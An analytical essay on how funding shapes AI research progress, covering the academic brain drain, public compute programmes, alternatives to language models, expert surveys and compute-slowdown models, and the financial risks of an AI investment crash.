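A researcher who wants to work with thousands of chips can move to a company that has them. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a 2025 study of nearly seven million papers. In its model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This compares two extreme groups, so it shows which researchers are more likely to leave, not how many do. Universities are losing some of the people most likely to lead their next research groups.

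Equipment seems to do less to attract academics to industry than one might expect. According to CSET, most academics did not name compute as a major factor that could make them leave for industry, although heavier users of compute were more likely to name it. Pay is the more obvious reason, since a typical researcher at a frontier laboratory earns about 20 times as much as a postdoc.

Sanders and Schneier want universities to compete for researchers on terms other than salary. They cite evidence that companies which let researchers publish can hire them for roughly 20% less than companies which forbid it. Freedom to publish gives universities an advantage, but a researcher who would give up 20% of a $1 million salary still expects $800,000. They also recommend raising the pay of graduate students and postdocs while limiting pay rises for star professors. This would probably keep more junior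 people in research, at the risk of losing more stars.

They go further and argue that companies are wrong to pay so much for individuals, because larger teams produce work with more impact. The studies they cite do show that teams matter, but one unusually good member can help a team a great deal, so the studies do not show that the money would do more if a company spread it evenly.

Moving to industry also changes what a researcher works on. Sanders and Schneier worry most about losing curiosity-driven research and independent criticism of the companies' systems. A company has little reason to pay for such criticism, however large its budget.

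### Public money for computing

Governments have mostly responded by offering computing power. The proposed National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) would give American researchers access to computers, data and support. Gelles and colleagues put the cost of the proposals at $2.25 billion. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included a pilot version of the NAIRR.

Anthropic bought compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 at a rate that would use up $2.25 billion in about ten weeks. That sum would still matter a lot to people with four GPUs. Spent entirely on chips at $3 an hour, it could give each of the 27,172 authors on CSET's list about three chips for a year. It could also pay for about 55 experiments, each using 10,000 chips for a month. Moravec and Hanson debated this choice between giving everyone a little equipment and giving a few people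 a lot.

An even split would help people whose projects are slightly too big for their machines, but it would not let anyone at a university study training at the largest scale. Concentrating the money would allow that, but a committee would have to choose the 55 experiments. Gelles and colleagues warn that an open offer to everyone could widen the gap between heavy users of compute and other researchers, because the heavy users are best placed to use more.

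Several respondents also doubted that a government could keep its computers modern and well supported. One wanted the state to fund "30-40 year investments in PEOPLE, not 3-5 year investments in hardware". Hardware does age quickly, but a programme that funds people can also be short-lived if its money stops, as the end of the NIH boom showed. Another respondent pointed out that moving a project to a new computing system takes skilled technical staff, a problem Moravec also had with the Connection Machine.

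In February 2025 the European Commission chose to concentrate funding in a few large sites, announcing an initial €20 billion for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The plan has since grown. A site of that size could run ten of the 10,000-chip experiments at once. Its value to research will depend on how its computing time is divided between researchers and companies with products to train. Public buyers also have to wait for chips and electricity, so the money will take years to have its full effect.

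In a smaller Swiss project, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus, a language model whose code, training data and development process are all public. It is meant for trustworthy use in industry and public administration, respects data licences and covers local European languages. Sanders and Schneier praise it for not trying to compete with the frontier laboratories. Public money paid for work that a company might have neglected, but the project was not meant to bring AGI closer.

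### Approaches outside language models

Some researchers think the field is backing the wrong method. To them, total funding matters less than how little of it goes to anything other than large language models.

Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularise the term AGI, argued for years that it could be built by spending a modest sum on the right design over about ten years. If he was right, AGI was being held back by the lack of a sum that a single rich donor could have provided. His own design, OpenCog, combines logical reasoning, learning and other methods around a shared store of knowledge.

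In December 2017 Goertzel's company SingularityNET raised about $36 million by selling a cryptocurrency, a method Musk rejected for OpenAI the following month. That was slightly more than OpenAI received in donations in all of 2017. Goertzel's projects later produced Hyperon, a rebuilt version of OpenCog, and contributed software to the humanoid robot Sophia, but they have not produced AGI.

This counts against Goertzel's claim, but it is not a clean test. SingularityNET's main business was a marketplace for AI services, so AGI research got only part of the money. Cryptocurrency prices also swing widely, so cryptocurrency is a poor way to fund ten years of steady research. Still, OpenAI's founders had also raised a modest sum, and concluded from their own experiments that it would not be nearly enough. That conclusion may be wrong for other designs. Supporters of a cheaper route would have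 to show that it improves with small amounts of money, as OpenAI's systems did before the company received large investments.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, complained in 2024 that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". In his view, AI progressed faster around 2015 with perhaps a thousand times fewer people, because they explored more directions. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has complained that basic AI research is hard to fund. Sutton can raise money because he is well known, but a less famous researcher with the same idea may not be able to.

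Chollet's claim about the pace of progress looks weaker now than it did in 2024, since systems built on language models have begun to do part of AI research themselves. But the case for funding other approaches does not depend on language models failing. If other approaches got 1% of the field's budget, doubling their funding would take only about 1% of the money for language-model research. If that research is already short of chips and experienced people, the loss might hardly slow it, while researchers working on other approaches could test twice as much.

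Investors have put large sums into new laboratories with different plans. Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, reportedly raised $2 billion in April 2025, before it had a product. In March 2026 AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised about $1 billion to build "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves instead of mainly predicting text. Anna Goldie's $335 million, mentioned earlier, also came from investors backing a new company. A billion dollars would pay for about 24 month-long experiments on 10,000 chips each, which is enough to test an approach seriously.

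These sums show that money is available for unusual ideas, at least when famous people propose them. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. This fits Sutton's complaint quite well. Investors cannot easily judge a new method before anyone has tried it at scale, so they judge the person. An unknown researcher must first produce evidence using a few chips, and a method that works well only at large scale may look worse than the standard one in such small tests.

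Supporting such people would cost little by the industry's standards. A postdoc paid $50,000 a year and using four H100s at $3 an hour each costs about $155,000 a year before overheads, so the billion dollars that AMI Labs raised would pay for about 6,400 years of that work. That would fund many attempts of the kind Moravec compared to lottery tickets. None of these attempts would have enough money for a large experiment, though, so any method that did well would soon need an investor too.

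## How much a cut in funding would slow progress

If investors stopped paying for large experiments, the harm to research would depend on how much money the field lost and for how long. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has asked researchers to estimate the effect of losing half the field's funding.

### What AI researchers estimated

For AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers how much less progress in AI capabilities there would have been if university and industry laboratories had had half as much funding over the previous decade. The median answer was 40% less.

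The group asked a new sample the question for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and the median answer was 35%. That survey had 738 participants, 17% of those contacted, though each saw only some of the questions. Both surveys also covered four other inputs to AI research.

| Imagined change over the past decade | Answers, 2016 | Progress lost, 2016 | Progress lost, 2022 | Implied elasticity, 2016 and 2022 |
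|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the funding | 68 | 40% | 35% | 0.74 and 0.62 |
| Half the researcher effort | 71 | 30% | 25% | 0.51 and 0.42 |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold, not 20-fold | 64 | 50% | 60% | 0.50 and 0.66 |
| Half the work on training data | 71 | 40% | 50% | 0.74 and 1.00 |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 59 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 and 1.00 |

The last column converts each median into an elasticity. If a share *s* of an input remains and progress falls by a share *d*, then

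elasticity = log(1 − *d*) / log(*s*)

For the 2022 funding question, the elasticity of progress with respect to funding is log(0.65) divided by log(0.5), or 0.62. At that elasticity, a 10% cut in funding slows progress by about 6%. If funding were permanently halved, ten years' progress would take a little over fifteen years.

The hardware question requires a different *s*. Computing would have cost four times as much by the end of the period, so a given budget would have bought a quarter as much. But the gap would have opened gradually and averaged only about a factor of two. Basing *s* on that average doubles the elasticities, to 1.0 and 1.3. The question also concerns the price of computers, which a funder of AI research can do little to change.

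*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey, conducted in October 2023, with 2,778 respondents. They again thought that a slower fall in hardware costs would have slowed progress most. Halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least, in their view, and a cut in funding came in between. Grace and colleagues thought the fairly even answers counted against the common view that cheap computing drives most AI progress.

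The 2022 medians are hard to reconcile. If halving funding also halved the number of researchers and the amount of computing, the separate answers for those two inputs would imply a loss of about 53% of progress, not the 35% given for funding. The answers agree only if halving funding cut researchers and computing by about a third, which could happen if salaries and chip prices fell along with budgets. But each person answered only some of the questions, and few are likely to have worked out the effect on prices.

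These estimates are opinions about a hypothetical past. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected. Both are hard to believe, because 0% means that halving funding would not have slowed progress at all, and 100% means that it would have stopped progress entirely. Some people may have written 100% to mean no loss because they thought they were estimating how much progress would remain. The sample answer of 20% in all five 2016 questions may also have led people to give low numbers.

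The estimates also describe a field that had much less money. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was about 500 times the yearly budget in the survey's example. A laboratory with $10 million may have to give up an experiment that a laboratory with $10 billion can easily afford, but the largest experiments have grown with the budgets.

Besiroglu and colleagues' study of computer-vision models gives some support for an elasticity below 1. They estimate that halving both compute and human skill would slow progress by 25% to 28%, somewhat less than the survey medians for funding.

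### What happens when computing grows more slowly

The surveys asked about a decade with less money throughout. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead models what happens if computing keeps growing, but more slowly.

Progress here is measured by the time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system can complete in half of its attempts, where length is how long the task takes a person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the measure and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

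In the model, the horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of the algorithms *A*. Algorithms improve by the same kind of formula as in Whitfill and Wu's model, with the compute used for experiments, *E*, in place of research effort:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Because β is above zero, each percentage improvement takes more experiments than the last. If *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that rate. At recent growth rates, this adjustment takes only months.

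If training and experimental compute also grow together, then

growth of *Y* = *e* × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here *e* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Compute and the horizon have both grown at roughly constant rates, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that *e* is constant too. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the horizon.

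The three researchers tested part of this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families that each include several sizes trained in nearly the same way. A single slope relating compute to the horizon explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently training used compute. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude, but it bends slightly at the top, and most of the horizons were estimated from other test scores instead of measured directly. The researchers don't consider the result decisive.

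The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which had appeared in the press. In those projections, growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. If growth continues after 2030 at the rate projected for 2029–2030, and a dollar keeps buying more computation each year as before, AI systems that can do a one-month task half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For systems that succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years.

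The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the work towards them falls in the slow period. Even then, OpenAI's spending would still rise every year, but by smaller percentages.

In this model, a permanent loss of compute delays progress much less than slower growth does, as long as growth resumes after the loss. OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year, so losing half the compute would delay progress by about seven months, the time the horizon takes to double. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, gives a similar comparison, in which halving the horizon delays the one-month milestone by 0.6 years, while making the horizon take twice as long to double delays it by 4.8 years.

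The survey respondents expected a much larger effect from a permanent halving. Losing 35% of a decade's progress would leave the field about three and a half years behind. The two answers differ because, in the model, compute grows so fast that a laboratory with half as much soon reaches any given level. If compute grew only 20% a year, a laboratory would need 3.8 years to make up for losing half of it. The 2016 respondents' answers may be reasonable for the period they had in mind, much of which came before budgets grew so quickly.

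The model's largest assumption is that only compute limits the improvement of algorithms. This is close to assuming that σ between researchers and compute is zero, which the evidence neither establishes nor rules out. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes human researchers. The result is the same if growth in the number of researchers slows along with growth in compute, as it probably would in a funding crisis, when laboratories have less money for both.

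If AI systems can do research, progress could stop depending on funding. In the Whitfill model, algorithms still improve with a fixed stock of chips, but by a smaller percentage each year. In about half of Tadepalli's simulations, progress accelerates even with a fixed stock. But Tadepalli leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and the Whitfill model leaves out the labour that AI systems can supply. Forecasts of a long delay therefore depend heavily on whether better use of existing chips can replace new ones.

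A delay in reaching the one-month milestone also need not delay AGI by the same amount. According to METR's paper, AGI would have an infinite time horizon because it could finish tasks of any length. A horizon that doubled at a steady rate would never become infinite, so the trend must speed up at some point if people are to build AGI. A funding cut could delay AGI substantially if it came before the speed-up, but might have little effect if it came afterwards.

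### Why growth may slow around 2030 anyway

Many people who forecast AI expect limits on money, electricity and skilled labour to slow its growth around 2030. For example, if Anthropic's recent compute bill of close to $40 billion a year tripled every year, it would pass $1 trillion in 2029. If the company doubled its 2026 capacity of about 3.5 gigawatts every year, it would reach 56 gigawatts in 2030, more than a tenth of average electricity use in the United States.

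The same problem applies to staff numbers. If Anthropic's staff kept growing at the recent rate of about 2.7-fold a year, the company would have about 280,000 employees by late 2030. It could hire that many people, but not that many with experience training large models.

None of these limits is fixed. A company whose revenue triples every year can afford to triple its spending every year, and better chips do more computation per unit of electricity. METR's paper predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and that extra work on algorithms would make up for part of the loss. Even so, spending eventually becomes so large that its growth has to slow unless AI brings in a substantial share of the world's income.

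The years before 2030 are especially important because compute is expected to grow faster then than afterwards. A hundredfold increase takes a little over four years if compute triples every year, but more than eleven if it grows by 50% a year. A funding crash during the fast period could delay the next hundredfold increase until well into the 2030s, though much of that delay might have happened without a crash.

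### How a loss of confidence would reach a laboratory

On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England warned that risks in the global financial system had grown. It expected hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, to issue more than $305 billion of debt that year (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The AI sector as a whole borrowed more than most governments, including Britain's, borrow in a year.

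World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* reports that the hyperscalers' AI bonds were more than double the previous year's and made up about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. The Bank of England expected the sector to need even more money in 2027.

Bonds are only part of what these companies owe. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments came to more than $4 trillion, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*. These commitments are promises to pay that do not appear among a company's debts, such as a guarantee of someone else's loan.

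These promises depend on one another. A developer sets up a separate company to build a data centre and borrows to pay for it. A hyperscaler reassures the lenders by leasing the building or guaranteeing the debt. An AI laboratory then promises to rent the machines for several years and expects revenue from its customers to cover the rent. If those customers spend less than expected, the laboratory still owes the hyperscaler, which still owes the lenders. The Bank warned that such arrangements could come under strain if expectations of AI revenue fell.

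Funding can also become scarce even if no borrower defaults. Business Standard reported that some private credit funds, which are non-bank lenders, had become choosier about data-centre deals. Trouble at one company can make lenders wary of similar projects elsewhere, so a laboratory with good finances could lose its next data centre because the developer could not borrow.

A moderate rise in interest rates would do less harm than a refusal to lend. One extra percentage point on $305 billion of debt costs about $3 billion a year, which is small compared with what the hyperscalers spend. If lenders refused to provide the money, the companies would have to use their own income or build less.

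Major share indices had already fallen about 4% to 6% over three months by the time of the warning, with little effect on other markets so far, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. World Journal reports that Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in value in a single week, then recovered part of it. The Bank of England thought hedge funds had made the swings larger by reducing the borrowing behind their investments.

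In July the Bank of England said investors were counting on wide and profitable use of AI, successful construction of data centres, and easy access to finance (Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026)). These depend on each other. If finance becomes scarce, construction slows, and laboratories have less capacity to sell to the customers whose payments were supposed to justify the loans.

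A central bank's job is to look for dangers, so its warnings are not forecasts. The July summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also noted that good earnings had caused part of the rise in share prices, and that there was little sign of AI companies crowding out other borrowers.

### How far revenue has replaced investors

Laboratories depend less on investors than they did a year or two ago, at least for their current costs. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic's revenue covered only half of its compute bill in the first half of 2025, but rose to $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. The company lost $567 million in the third quarter, so revenue paid for about 97% of its operating costs.

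Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing over the coming years, and Understanding AI calculates that it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to pay for it. In the third quarter, its revenue was running at $67 billion a year. That was 45% higher than three months earlier, but growth had slowed from the previous quarter, when revenue more than doubled.

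The table shows how long the $132 billion Anthropic held in June would last if investors provided nothing more and other costs stayed at their level in the third quarter of 2026.

| Revenue | Compute bill | Shortfall per quarter | Cash lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | $0.6 billion | Decades |
| Halves | Unchanged | $9 billion | 3.7 years |
| Unchanged | Doubles | $10.5 billion | 3.1 years |
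| Unchanged | Quadruples | $30 billion | 1.1 years |

Anthropic could therefore keep running at its present size through a long crash, but it could not keep doubling its computing power for long unless revenue kept growing too. A crash might reduce that revenue, since some of its customers are start-ups that pay for AI with investors' money.

*Finance and AI Timelines*, an online discussion, includes the argument that a laboratory funded only by its own revenue would reach AGI much more slowly than one with investors. The argument was stronger when laboratories had little revenue. By late 2026 it applied mainly to laboratories' next expansion and to laboratories with nothing to sell.

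Laboratories that can work only for as long as their investors' money lasts, such as Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs, would be in the most danger. A long crash could therefore do more damage to alternatives to language models than to language models, which have paying customers.

### What a laboratory would cut first

A laboratory short of cash would first cut spending it had not yet committed to. It could stop hiring, postpone new data centres and let short-term rentals expire. Short-term computing made up about half of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026, so the company could shed a lot of capacity quickly.

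Companies would next cut research without an early payoff. *Finance and AI Timelines* also records the view that OpenAI could improve its profits mainly by cutting research and development, much of which is compute for research. Chips that serve customers earn money immediately, whereas an experiment may earn nothing for years. If Anthropic shifted chips from research to serving customers until research's share of its compute fell from two-thirds back to half, research would lose a quarter of its compute. At the growth rates in the Whitfill model, that loss would set research back by about three months.

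But this only makes sense if there are customers for the extra capacity. In a crash caused by weak demand, a laboratory could be paying for chips its customers don't want to use, under contracts it cannot cancel. In 2026, a $41 million experiment might have cost the laboratory $280 million in lost sales. After such a crash, there would be no sales to lose. Running the experiment would cost almost nothing beyond what the laboratory already owed, so research might get more chips after a fall in demand than before it.

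The owners of the machines would also have good reason to keep them running. Nvidia's GB300 uses roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about 21 cents an hour. Even the less powerful B200 rented for more than $5 an hour in August 2026. Rents could fall by 90% and still cover the electricity, though not the loan used to buy the chips. If the owner went bankrupt, a new one could buy the machines cheaply and rent them out at a profit.

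Invezz's *The AI bubble may burst, but it won’t be as bad as many think* (2025) also argues that owners of idle data centres would cut prices sharply to attract customers. If rents fell by half, a university group with a fixed grant could rent eight chips instead of four.

Cheap computing after a crash would help researchers most in the first two or three years. OpenAI's Sam Altman has reportedly compared the enthusiasm for AI with the dotcom boom (Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*). That boom left behind fibre-optic cables that carried internet traffic for decades, whereas AI chips fall behind newer models within a few years. Researchers could replace the ageing chips with better ones only if chip makers kept developing new generations.

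Researchers' pay would probably fall by more than their numbers. Much of their pay is in shares, so it falls automatically when share prices do. If η, the elasticity of supply, is 0.5 and the field's wage bill halves, pay falls by 37% and the number of researchers by 21%. Most people who know how to train large models would stay, since rival laboratories would also have less to offer them. Fewer students would choose the field, but this would cause a shortage only years later.

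### Months or years

In an exchange on the writer Benjamin Todd's newsletter, one participant argued that a burst bubble would end the exponential growth of investment, and probably of the workforce, which would slow progress in both computing and algorithms. The participant argued that this would harm AI more than most technologies. Losing investors would hardly have hurt the iPhone, for example, because Apple held over $250 billion in cash in 2017 with no good way to invest it. Another participant agreed that a large and lasting fall in compute investment would slow AI a lot, but added that share prices can crash without investment falling much.

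A contributor to *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, another online discussion, expected a much smaller effect. They thought the compute behind new models could grow 200-fold to 400-fold by 2031, and that a burst bubble might reduce the final figure by up to a factor of three, which would still leave growth of about 70-fold to 130-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the loss is about a fifth of the total growth, or roughly one year out of five. This estimate of the loss depends on the factor of three, which is a guess.

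The two sides disagree more about how long a crash would last than about how AI research works. The table applies the Whitfill model to a milestone that would be four years away if research compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year.

| What happens to research compute | Years to the milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 4 | None |
| Falls by half, then grows as before | 4.6 | 7 months |
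| Falls by two-thirds, then grows as before | 4.9 | 11 months |
| No growth for two years, then grows as before | 6 | 2 years |
| Growth slows to 1.8-fold a year for good | 8 | 4 years |
| Growth slows to 1.3-fold a year for good | 18 | 14 years |

A sudden fall to a third of today's computing would delay progress far less than growth slowing to 30% a year, provided the fast growth comes back after the fall. The last row is the least reliable, because it assumes that for 14 extra years nobody finds a way to make progress with less computing.

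Installed computing is unlikely to fall by half or two-thirds, since owners would keep their machines running. A pause in growth is more plausible. Laboratories order capacity a year or more ahead, so chips already on order would keep arriving after investors lost confidence, provided that suppliers and lenders honoured their contracts. Growth would stall later, when the chips that laboratories would otherwise have ordered during the crash were due. If investors came back within a year, research might lose about a year of growth in computing. A delay of one to two years is therefore a reasonable guess for such a crash, though the larger companies could shorten it by spending their own income.

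A delay of four years or more would require investors to stay away, or to return only for projects that pay quickly. This could happen if AI revenue levelled off far below what the laboratories have promised to spend. Slower growth in computing power would then make new models less impressive, giving customers less reason to spend more. AI systems that do research could break this cycle by improving the models without new chips.

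How much of a delay is due to lost funding therefore depends on what caused the crash. Higher interest rates or a war could drive investors away while research was going well, and the loss of money would then cause the delay. But investors might also leave because new models had disappointed them, as funders did before some of the AI winters. Research would already have slowed by then, so restoring the budgets would recover only part of the lost time.
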